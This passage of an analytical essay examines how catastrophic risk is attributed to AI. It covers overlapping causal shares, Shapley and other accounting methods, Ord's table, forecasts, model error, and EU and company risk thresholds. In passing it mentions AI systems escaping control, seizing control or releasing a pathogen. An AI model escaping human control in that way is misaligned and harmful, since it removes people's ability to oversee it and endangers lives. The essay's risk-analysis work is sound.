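The shares can add up to 120% whenever causes interact. Suppose that an invasion of Taiwan leads to fighting between China and the US, which ends in a nuclear war. Either preventing the invasion or keeping the US out of the fighting would have prevented the nuclear war, so it counts in full toward the shares of both the invasion and the US-China fighting. In the simplest case, where a catastrophe needs two causes and cannot happen any other way, each cause has a share of 100% and the sum is 200%.

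The events may also have a common cause. An invasion of Taiwan and a clash between Russia and the US would both suggest that world leaders had become more reckless, and that recklessness can raise several of the shares at once even if none of the events causes another.

Each share is therefore an answer to a separate question about removing one event and leaving the rest alone. They cannot be added to find out what would happen if all eight were removed. If the events were independent and their effects multiplied, the right method would be to multiply what each removal leaves behind:

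0.57 × 0.83 × 0.89 × 0.78 × 0.90 × 0.91 × 0.95 × 0.97 ≈ 0.25

If the eight events were independent, together they would account for about 75% of the risk. They are not, so the true figure could be higher or lower. Adding a ninth share for AI would make this problem worse, because AI would add to the risk partly by making some of these conflicts more likely.

The individual shares are not very reliable either, because they combine medians from different people. Suppose three experts put the chance of an invasion at 5%, 25% and 30%, and their multipliers are 2.3, 1.2 and 3. The medians are 25% and 2.3, the same as in the survey, and they give a share of 43%. But the three experts' own shares are about 7%, 7% and 86%, with a median of 7%. The shares also depend on which panel is used. The superforecasters' medians give 21% for Taiwan and 9% for Iran, about half the experts' figures.

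### Four ways to remove the overlap

An analyst who needs a total has several ways to stop the same catastrophe from appearing twice. Here are the results for the five kinds of catastrophe in the first example, where the correct total is 8%:

| Method | AI | Pathogens | Nuclear weapons | Overlap | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| But-for test, uncorrected | 4% | 2% | 4% | | 10% |
| Sort by immediate hazard | 2% | 2% | 4% | | 8% |
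| Sort by earliest cause | 4% | 1% | 3% | | 8% |
| Give overlaps their own category | 2% | 1% | 3% | 2% | 8% |
| Split overlaps by Shapley value | 3% | 1.5% | 3.5% | | 8% |

All four corrections give the right total, yet AI's part of it ranges from 2% to 4%.

Sorting by immediate hazard is easiest, because people can usually agree on what killed the victims. It also fits the way governments and researchers already divide the work. But half of AI's contribution is counted under pathogens and nuclear weapons, so a reader who looks only at the AI column will underestimate it. The analyst also needs a rule for classifying cases where an AI system escapes control and releases a pathogen.

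Sorting by earliest cause keeps AI's whole contribution together, but the earliest cause is hard to identify. The graduate's wish to kill people may have come before the AI system, and the virus may have existed in nature before either. As Stanford HAI points out, a chain of but-for causes can go back to the Big Bang. Any list sorted this way needs a rule about how far back to go, like the tournament's one-year limit, and changing the rule changes the figures.

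In practice, people pick the cause that seems most important, and their choice depends on what the AI system did. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, studied how people judge causes when a human and an AI system both contribute to a harm. Participants held the AI more responsible when it had chosen how to reach a human's goal, or had chosen the goal as well. When it had little autonomy, they held the human responsible. Even when the human and the AI did the same thing, participants tended to see the human's action as the more important cause. Survey respondents who think this way would leave the graduate's epidemic out of AI risk if the chatbot only answered questions, and might include it if an AI agent had planned the attack.

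Giving overlaps their own category preserves the most information. A reader can add the 2% overlap to AI's 2% to get the total risk that depends on AI, or leave it out to get the risk from AI systems acting on their own. The drawback is that three causes require seven categories and five require 31, and surveys rarely include questions about the combinations. Adding one question about each important pair would be enough. For example, respondents could estimate the probability of an epidemic that would have been extremely unlikely without AI.

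The Shapley value, which comes from the theory of how to share the gains from cooperation, divides the overlap by averaging what each factor adds across every order in which the factors could arrive. The calculation starts with a world that has no AI, dangerous pathogens or nuclear weapons, and adds them one at a time. If AI comes first, it adds 2 percentage points of risk, all from systems acting on their own. If it comes second, it adds 3 points, because it can also contribute to epidemics or nuclear war, depending on which factor is already present. If it comes last, it adds 4. The three factors can arrive in six orders, and AI takes each position in two of them, so its average contribution is 3 points.

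This treats the causes evenly, and the parts always add up to the total. However, the 3% does not describe the effect of any real decision. Removing AI from the world as it is, for example, would lower the risk by 4 points. The result also depends on how finely the analyst divides the causes. If they list unscreened orders of genetic material as another necessary cause of the AI-assisted epidemic, AI's part of that epidemic falls from a half to a third, even though the world has not changed. The calculation also needs a risk estimate for every combination of factors, which means eight estimates for three factors and 1,024 for ten.

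For most purposes, a separate category for the overlap is the best choice. The other three methods require the analyst to decide how to assign the overlap to individual risks, and readers cannot undo that decision unless the analyst also publishes the size of the overlap.

### What published totals include

Ord's table in *The Precipice* is the best-known attempt to cover every existential risk. For the next century, it gives 10% for unaligned AI, 3.3% for engineered pandemics, 3.3% for unforeseen dangers from human activity and 2% for other such dangers. Nuclear war, climate change and other environmental damage get 0.1% each, and natural pandemics and other natural disasters get 0.01% each. These add up to about 19%, but Ord's total is one in six, or 16.7%.

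Ord's total is about 2 points lower than the sum of his separate risks. Part of that difference would arise even if the risks were independent, because the chance of at least one existential catastrophe would then be 17.8%, and rounding could account for the rest. We therefore can't tell from the table whether Ord made any allowance for AI's effect on other hazards.

*Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, a commentary on the table, points out that "unaligned AI" could mean several things. The narrowest reading covers systems that do not try to do what their operators want. Broader readings add systems that make catastrophic mistakes, systems that faithfully serve a malicious operator, and systems that unintentionally destabilise nuclear strategy. Ord concentrates on an AI system that seizes control, but also mentions deliberate misuse as a separate threat. According to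 the commentary, it is unclear whether the 10% includes misuse and, if not, whether Ord considered that threat negligible or did not estimate it.

The choice of reading has little effect on Ord's total. Suppose that half of the risk from engineered pandemics depends on AI. If Ord counted that half under both AI and pandemics, about 1.7 of the 19 percentage points in his rows are duplicates. If he counted it only under pandemics, nothing is double-counted, but AI's full contribution is about 11.7% instead of 10%. The ambiguity barely matters for nuclear war, because that whole row is only 0.1%.

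Ord attributed 1.7 points of risk to great-power war, but these are risk that war adds to AI, pandemics and the other rows, so they are already in the table. Adding a row for great-power war would count them twice. For the same reason, a table sorted by hazard should not include an estimate of how much AI adds to nuclear risk.

*Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too*, an entry in a 2023 essay contest, estimates the risk of existential catastrophe if developers build artificial general intelligence by 2070. Loss of control over such a system accounts for 5.7 percentage points, and other AI-related catastrophes, including nuclear wars and engineered pandemics that AI made worse, account for 6.0. The essay avoids counting mixed cases twice by assigning them to loss of control. For example, if a misaligned system damages people's ability to reason about the world,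 and this leads to a nuclear war, the war counts as loss of control. Assigning mixed cases to the other category would lower the 5.7 and raise the 6.0 without changing their sum.

The essay's starting estimate is less reliable than its categories. In May 2023, Metaculus gave a 38% chance of a global catastrophe by 2100 and a 46% chance that AI would be the cause if one happened, which multiply to about 17%. The essay divides this by 65%, its figure for the chance of artificial general intelligence by 2070, to get a 26% risk of an AI-related catastrophe. But the 46% comes from the Ragnarök series. If the shares in that series still added up to 132%, scaling them to 100% would reduce the 26% to about 20%.

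The essay may also err in the other direction. It attributes 65% of the AI-related catastrophes to something other than loss of control, although the Metaculus question was about an AI failure. If forecasters put AI-assisted epidemics under biotechnology, the 26% leaves many of them out. In Metaculus's own forecast, which gives more weight to people with better records, the risk of an AI catastrophe was only about 6% in September 2023. The correction for overlap is small compared with the difference between the two forecasts.

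Other estimates of AI risk cover different outcomes. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) notes that people who quote a "p(doom)", their probability of an AI catastrophe, disagree on what doom means. Some mean extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that one question in the later project, which brought together sceptics and people worried about AI, covered extinction caused by AI and cases where misuse or misalignment of AI at least halved the population and badly reduced human wellbeing. The worried group gave this a 40% chance over the next 1,000 years and the sceptics gave it 30%. An engineered epidemic that depended on AI could count towards both figures.

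Some studies of AI risk deal almost entirely with dangers that other risk estimates already cover. Researchers writing in Scientific American asked whether AI could cause human extinction through nuclear weapons or pathogens. They concluded that a nuclear war started by AI would probably leave survivors, but that pandemics were a plausible threat. A single pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, so they also considered several pathogens used together. Adding a probability for that scenario to a general estimate of the risk from engineered pathogens would count it twice.

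A reader who wants to combine such figures should first find out where each of them puts an AI-assisted epidemic:

| Estimate | Figure | Does an AI-assisted epidemic count as AI risk? |
|---|---|---|
| Tournament superforecasters, extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | Yes, if it was very unlikely without AI |
| Ord, existential catastrophe within a century | 10% | Unclear |
| 2023 contest essay, existential catastrophe if general AI arrives by 2070 | 11.7% | Yes, mostly in the 6.0 points for causes other than loss of control |
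| Later project, extinction or severe collapse within 1,000 years | 30% to 40% | Yes, if it is severe enough |

### Choosing what to do

Overlap does no harm when the aim is to choose a single way of reducing risk. In the first example, where the total risk is 8%, removing AI's contribution would lower the total by 4 percentage points, removing dangerous pathogens by 2, and removing nuclear weapons by 4. These reductions add up to 10 points, more than the total risk, but that does not matter to a government that can afford only one programme. It needs to compare each reduction with the cost of the programme that would achieve it.

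Overlap can even be useful, because it shows there is more than one way to prevent the same catastrophe. If AI safeguards and a screening law could each stop the graduate's epidemic, the government can choose whichever is cheaper or more certain to work. It is no worse off if two departments both claim the benefit.

People do not need an agreed total to set priorities either. Tournament participants also said how they would divide money and researchers among different risks. Superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were almost twice as likely as AI to kill a tenth of humanity by 2100, but they gave AI the largest share of an extra $10,000 and of 100 new researchers. They put nuclear weapons first only in a survey after the tournament, when they divided $50 billion in an imagined world with no existing spending. Hadshar suggests that they thought AI was underfunded at the margin, which is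 a reason for spending that a list of probabilities would not include.

The argument fails for anyone choosing a combination of programmes. Dealing with pathogens and nuclear weapons together would remove 6 points of risk, but dealing with AI and pathogens would remove only 5, because either programme would prevent the AI-assisted epidemic. Adding the separate reductions counts that epidemic twice and gives 6 for both pairs. A government that relied on those sums would think the pairs equally good, and might choose the worse one if it were slightly cheaper.

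Overlap also matters when a decision depends on the total, such as when a government sets a limit on acceptable risk or decides its overall spending on preventing catastrophes. If the true total is 8%, an estimate of 10% overstates the danger by a quarter. If the government divides a fixed budget in proportion to each risk, the AI-assisted epidemic would receive money under two headings, or it might receive none if the department responsible for each heading assumes that the other is paying.

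## Whether treating AI as a risk factor hides uncertainty

The claim that "AI doubles the risk of a large epidemic" means little without the baseline risk, however precise it sounds, and forecasters disagree widely about that baseline. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked for the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, the middle half of the answers ranged from 0.005% to 1%. Across that range, doubling the risk would add anywhere from 0.005 percentage points to a full point, a 200-fold difference. If every such outbreak killed 100,000 people, that would mean between five and 1,000 extra expected deaths that year.

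The objection to treating AI as a risk factor is that it encourages people to quote the multiplier and forget the baseline risk. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) illustrates this by comparing heart attacks with shark attacks. A 5% rise in fatal heart attacks would be a disaster, but the same rise in fatal shark attacks would hardly show up in the statistics.

Officials who have to act on a probability tend to give its value both before and after a change. In early 2025 Antony Blinken, then US secretary of state, explained why the United States had been reluctant to give Ukraine long-range weapons. According to Kwong and colleagues, he spoke of the chance of Russian nuclear use going from 5% to 15%. If he had spoken only of a tripling, listeners would not have known how likely nuclear use was.

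The spread of outbreak forecasts narrowed after the forecasters saw the laboratory trial's results and each other's answers. This is only somewhat reassuring, because the trial provided no evidence about how many people want to start an epidemic, and some of the narrowing probably came from forecasters adjusting to each other's answers.

### How uncertainty grows in a product

An analyst who builds an estimate from parts has to multiply several numbers, each of them uncertain. Suppose the annual risk of an epidemic is the chance that someone attempts an attack, times the chance that they succeed in making the pathogen, times the chance that it spreads. The analyst's middle guess for each is 10%, but 2% and 50% seem just as likely. If the three are independent, there are 27 equally likely combinations:

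| Annual risk | Chance that this is the true risk | Contribution to the mean (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0008% | 4% | less than 0.001 |
| 0.004% | 11% | less than 0.001 |
| 0.02% | 22% | 0.004 |
| 0.1% | 26% | 0.03 |
| 0.5% | 22% | 0.11 |
| 2.5% | 11% | 0.28 |
| 12.5% | 4% | 0.46 |

The median is 0.1%, the same figure the analyst gets by multiplying the three middle guesses. The mean is 0.88%, almost nine times as high. More than half of the mean comes from the bottom row, the one case in 27 where all three factors are at their worst.

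The mean is the right figure for expected deaths, because someone who doesn't know which row is true should weight each row by its probability, which gives the mean. If the epidemic would kill a million people, expected deaths are about 8,800 a year, while using the median would give 1,000. But published estimates are usually medians or products of middle guesses, as with the 12,000 extra deaths a year in Righetti's model of lone attackers.

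A forecaster who gives one overall probability should already have averaged over the possibilities, so this gap appears mainly when an analyst combines separate guesses, and it grows with the number of factors. Suppose three independent factors each have a lognormal distribution, with a 90% range from a tenth of the median to ten times the median. Their product has a 90% range from about 1/54 of its median to 54 times its median, and its mean is about 19 times its median. If the errors were perfectly correlated, the range would extend to 1,000 times the median in either direction, but independent errors partly cancel.

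Multiplying a middle guess for each factor also hides the chance that a risk is very low. *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2018) illustrates this with the question of why nobody has found intelligent aliens. If nine conditions for intelligent life each have a probability of 0.1, their product is one in a billion, which suggests that a galaxy with so many stars should contain intelligent life. If the probabilities are uncertain, the product may well be about one in 200 billion, and an empty galaxy would not be surprising.

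In the epidemic example, there is an 85% chance that the true risk is below the mean, so an optimist could fairly conclude that we probably live in one of the safer worlds. This does not reduce expected deaths, which already account for the safer worlds, but it makes finding out which world we live in more valuable.

The multiplier is uncertain too, and it may depend on the baseline. Suppose the baseline is equally likely to be 0.01% or 1%, and AI is equally likely to multiply it by 1.2 or by 5. If the two are unrelated, AI adds 1.06 percentage points on average. If the larger multiplier always goes with the higher baseline, AI adds 2 points on average, and if it always goes with the lower baseline, 0.12. The average baseline and the average multiplier are the same in all three cases.

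Forecasters who give a high baseline risk for epidemics may well give a low multiplier for AI. Someone who expects many accidental leaks from professional laboratories, for example, will have a high baseline but won't expect a chatbot for beginners to change it much. If so, multiplying a typical baseline by a typical multiplier would overstate what AI adds. Analysts could check this by publishing each forecaster's baseline and multiplier together instead of two separate medians.

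### When the calculation itself is wrong

Wider ranges for the inputs do not help if the model has the wrong structure or contains a mistake. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculated risk is only the probability of disaster on the assumption that the argument behind it is sound. If X is the disaster and A means that the argument is sound, then:

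P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Suppose also that there is a one in a thousand chance that the report's argument is flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe if it is. The overall probability is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

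One in a thousand is a low estimate of the chance that the report contains a flaw. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if all papers faced the same scrutiny as those in top journals, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Mistakes also happen when the stakes are high. In 1954 American physicists predicted that the Castle Bravo nuclear test would yield 4 to 8 megatons. It yielded 15, because their model did not account for how one form of lithium would react, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.

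The paper's main case is the safety of particle colliders, which some people feared could destroy the Earth. A safety analysis of one collider put the risk below two in a billion per year, using an argument of about 30 steps. Even a one in 10,000 chance of error at each step would give a 0.3% chance of at least one error. Other researchers found a flaw in the reasoning five years after the collider started running. Their corrected estimate of the risk was even lower, so a flaw in an argument for safety does not mean that the danger is real.

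Model error matters much less when the calculated risk is moderate than when it is tiny. Ord and colleagues note that an allowance for error that doubles a risk of 0.001% would raise a risk of 10% only to 10.001%. Nearly any alternative to a tiny estimate is higher, but a mistake in a moderate one, such as the 1% a year in Righetti's model with AI, could just as easily have made it too high as too low.

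Estimates of the chance of accidental nuclear war are small enough for model error to matter. In the earlier fault tree with invented numbers, the annual chance of an inadvertent launch was 0.009% without AI and 0.046% with it, about five times as high. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the tree leaves out something important, and that the annual risk would then be 1%, with or without AI. The two figures become 0.059% and 0.094%, so AI multiplies the risk by 1.6 but still adds about 0.035 percentage points. If AI also doubled the risk from whatever the tree leaves out, it would add 0.085 points in total. Model error can therefore greatly reduce the multiplier. Whether it barely changes the risk difference or more than doubles it depends on how AI affects risks that the analyst has not modelled.

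Ord and colleagues admit that nobody knows much about the chance of disaster if an argument fails. Their formula can show that a reported figure is too low to believe, but it doesn't supply a better one. They suggest finding independent arguments for the same conclusion, since all of them would have to fail together. The later safety case for the Large Hadron Collider offered three in sequence: that tiny black holes would evaporate, that any that didn't evaporate could not shed their electric charge, and that even stable neutral ones would grow too slowly to matter. Forecasts of AI's effect on nuclear war lack this independent support because nearly all of them depend on the same kind of expert judgement.

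### Slow harms and dangers that rise together

Most of the studies cover one hazard over a fixed period. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, argues that researchers have focused on "decisive" risks, in which a very powerful AI system causes a sudden catastrophe, and neglected "accumulative" ones. In an accumulative catastrophe, many smaller harms from AI weaken society until a shock it could once have survived causes a permanent collapse.

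Kasirzadeh's illustration is set in 2040. Years of fabricated news have destroyed trust, automation has put many people out of work, and poorly secured household devices have given criminals a huge network to attack from. A cyberattack then cuts the power on three continents. Markets crash, people no longer believe official announcements, governments are too busy with domestic problems to cooperate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

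A conventional study of this scenario would probably estimate how much AI raises the chance of the cyberattack. It would miss most of AI's contribution, which was to make the attack much harder to survive. Suppose each of five slow harms makes a severe blackout 1.5 times as likely to lead to collapse. Five separate studies would each report a modest effect, and adding up the five increases would suggest that collapse is 3.5 times as likely, but if the harms compound, it is 7.6 times as likely.

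Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilisations have collapsed without humanity dying out or failing to recover, and replies that the modern world is far more tightly connected, as Covid showed when a local outbreak disrupted economies everywhere. Covid is good evidence that shocks spread quickly, but weak evidence that a collapse would be permanent, since those economies mostly recovered. Kasirzadeh also concedes that the scenario needs testing with simulations and historical data, and attaches no probability to it, so nobody can yet add accumulative risk to a total risk estimate.

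Researchers' questions leave out weakened defences, even though the definition of a risk factor covers them. Chin notes that discussions of AI often neglect second-order effects, such as the political instability that might follow mass unemployment. Such effects take years and pass through several institutions, so it is hard to write survey questions about them whose answers can later be checked.

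Separate studies also don't show that AI could make several dangers worse at once. Suppose there is a 20% chance that AI advances very fast over the next decade. If it does, an epidemic, a nuclear war and a collapse of the power grid each have a 5% chance. If it does not, each has a 0.5% chance. The overall probability of each is then 1.4%.

Treating the three dangers as independent gives a 4.1% chance of at least one catastrophe, close to the correct 4.0%. But it puts the chance of two or more at 0.06% when the correct figure is 0.15%, and a second catastrophe might strike a world that had not recovered from the first. The 4.0% also averages two very different futures, because the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 14% if AI advances fast and 1.5% if it does not. If the dangers were independent, an overestimate of one might offset an underestimate of another, but someone who misjudges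 the speed of AI will misjudge all three in the same direction.

### Why the split also reveals uncertainty

A single figure for the risk from AI, the usual alternative to a baseline and a multiplier, hides more than they do. Suppose two analysts agree that AI adds 0.5 percentage points to the annual risk of an epidemic but disagree about the baseline. One thinks the risk was 0.5% and AI has doubled it. The other thinks it was 0.05% and AI has made it 11 times as high. The first should worry about laboratories and terrorists even if all AI development stopped, while the second should worry mostly about AI.

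Suppose two other analysts agree that AI doubles the risk but have baselines of 0.005% and 1%. They need to discuss how many people want to cause an epidemic and how often laboratories have accidents, because more tests of chatbots will not settle their disagreement. The 200-fold spread that makes the multiplier look misleading is visible only because the Forecasting Research Institute asked for the baseline separately.

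Kwong and colleagues found something similar when they divided an imagined war into stages. Participants disagreed about whether an adversary would put its nuclear forces on alert before or after another 100 people had died. A single probability of nuclear war would have hidden that disagreement, even though it affects which warning signs a government should watch for.

Some decisions do not depend on the baseline risk. If one safeguard removes 80% of the risk that AI adds and another removes 40% at the same cost, the first is better whatever the baseline. A government deciding whether to buy a safeguard does need to know the baseline, but often only roughly. Suppose a safeguard costs $50 million a year and would prevent AI from doubling the risk of an epidemic that kills 100,000 people. A government that will spend $5 million to save a life should buy it if the baseline is above 0.01%. The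 forecasters' median was 0.3%, 30 times higher, so people who put the baseline at 0.1% and people who put it at 1% can still agree on the purchase, and only someone near the bottom of the range has reason to object.

Disagreement about probabilities does not set AI apart from other risks either. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) gives the example of the engineers who warned against launching the space shuttle Challenger in 1986, who also had no large statistical trials to rely on. Probabilities in risk management are often imprecise, contested and partly a matter of expert opinion. Refusing to use them does not avoid the choice, because doing nothing is one of the options.

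Treating AI as a risk factor therefore hides uncertainty when people quote a multiplier alone, but separating AI's effect from the danger it acts on does not in itself hide it. The separation doesn't work when AI is itself the hazard. Murray and colleagues observe that their method starts by estimating the risk without AI, so it applies differently to an AI system that escapes control, where there is no baseline without AI.

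### What the EU and AI companies ask for

Companies that sell the most advanced AI models in the European Union can follow a voluntary code of practice to meet their legal obligations. The European Commission can enforce the underlying rules from 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the code, companies must estimate the probability and severity of harm for each major risk from a model. They can express these estimates as ranges of percentages and euros, or with a word such as "moderate". The code requires "state of the art" methods but, as Jackson and colleagues point out, does not specify which ones qualify.

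Companies compare the result with risk tiers, which they define mainly by what a model can do, and may release the model only if the risk is acceptable. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, each company sets its own limit on risk but must do so beforehand, so it cannot adjust the limit to suit a model it wants to release.

The code takes some account of uncertainty. Companies must include a safety margin for errors in their tests and for safeguards that fail, and must describe the foreseeable conditions under which their case for releasing the model would no longer hold. They are also supposed to consider whether one risk could set off others, which addresses a small part of Kasirzadeh's concern. But each company assesses only its own models, and a margin that halves the acceptable risk offers little protection when forecasts of the baseline differ 200-fold.

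The code's instructions for estimating risk do not mention subtracting a baseline, but one of its other rules does depend on competitors' models. A company need not protect a model against theft if anyone can already download a more capable one. This makes sense, since a thief would gain nothing, but it also means a single open release can remove this duty for every weaker model.

By contrast, state laws in California and New York cover risks that materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, according to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026). A model can contribute without being the only cause, so these laws can apply to AI as a risk factor.

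Anterola and colleagues also compared the thresholds for cyberattacks that three leading companies had published by July 2026. A model crosses Google DeepMind's threshold if it gives attackers enough help to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI. OpenAI's thresholds describe abilities, such as automating entire attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, and specify no comparison. A model could therefore cross the lower of OpenAI's thresholds without crossing Google DeepMind's. Anthropic dropped cyberattacks as a formal category in February 2026 but continued to test for them.

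Other companies compare new models with whatever is already available. Microsoft, for example, considers how much a model adds to existing tools, including AI models that anyone can download. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave Microsoft 10% for how well risk modelling supported its thresholds. It also objected that this comparison makes Microsoft's assessment depend on how much risk other companies tolerate. GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* found that some companies allow themselves to weaken their safeguards if a competitor releases a similar model with weaker ones.

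### Limits on added risk when the baseline is disputed or rising

A limit on added risk needs a baseline, which can be uncertain even for a common crime. Anterola and colleagues use an estimate that cybercrime without AI costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Losses reported to the FBI in 2024 came to only $16.6 billion. Suppose a regulator bans any model that adds more than $10 billion a year in damage, and a new model would raise the damage by 3%. The same model would be legal at the bottom of the range (adding $3 billion) but banned at the central estimate ($15 billion) or the top ($30 billion). For biological attacks, Anterola and colleagues considered the evidence too thin to justify any numerical limit.

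A limit on the percentage increase would avoid that dispute, but it fails when the baseline rises with each release. Suppose every new model raises the annual risk of an epidemic by a fifth over its predecessor. Here is the first release that each of three rules would block, for three possible levels of risk without AI:

| Rule | 0.03% without AI | 0.3% without AI | 3% without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
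| No model may raise the existing risk by more than 25% | None | None | None |
| No model may add more than 0.1 points to the existing risk | 17th | 4th | 1st |
| All models together may add no more than 0.2 points | 12th | 3rd | 1st |

The percentage rule has the same result in every column because it never blocks anything. Ten releases would raise a 0.3% risk to 1.9%. The other two rules eventually stop the increase, but when they do depends heavily on the disputed baseline. A company could also get around the middle rule by splitting one improvement into several smaller releases.

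*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) warns of a "boiling frog" dynamic, in which total risk climbs undetected because companies keep moving the baseline. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* finds that companies' safety policies are inconsistent about whether they compare a model with a world without modern AI, such as one with only 2023 technology, or with the riskiest models already available. The problem is most serious for models that anyone can download, because a company cannot withdraw them. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that a company should never justify releasing such a model by comparing it with the company's own previous release.

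Comparing a model with the best one already available is sometimes a fair way to judge how much risk it adds. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) states that a new open model adds very little risk if it only matches cheap tools that everyone has. It also warns that this may change, since users can later retrain an open model and remove its protections.

The comparison is most misleading when several companies are dangerous at once. The discussion of the forum post *marginal risk is bs* uses the example of three AI developers who each have an independent 80% chance of causing a disaster. The chance of at least one disaster is 99.2%. With only two developers, it would still be 96%, so each developer can truthfully claim to add only 3.2 percentage points. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* describes how this could become self-fulfilling, with each company behaving recklessly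 partly because it expects its competitors to.

A limit on the total risk that all models add would prevent this, but no single company can apply it. In the middle column of the table, the first two models use up most of the allowance, and the rule blocks the third even though it raises the risk by the same proportion. Someone would have to decide whether the third company must wait or the first two must add safeguards to make room for it.
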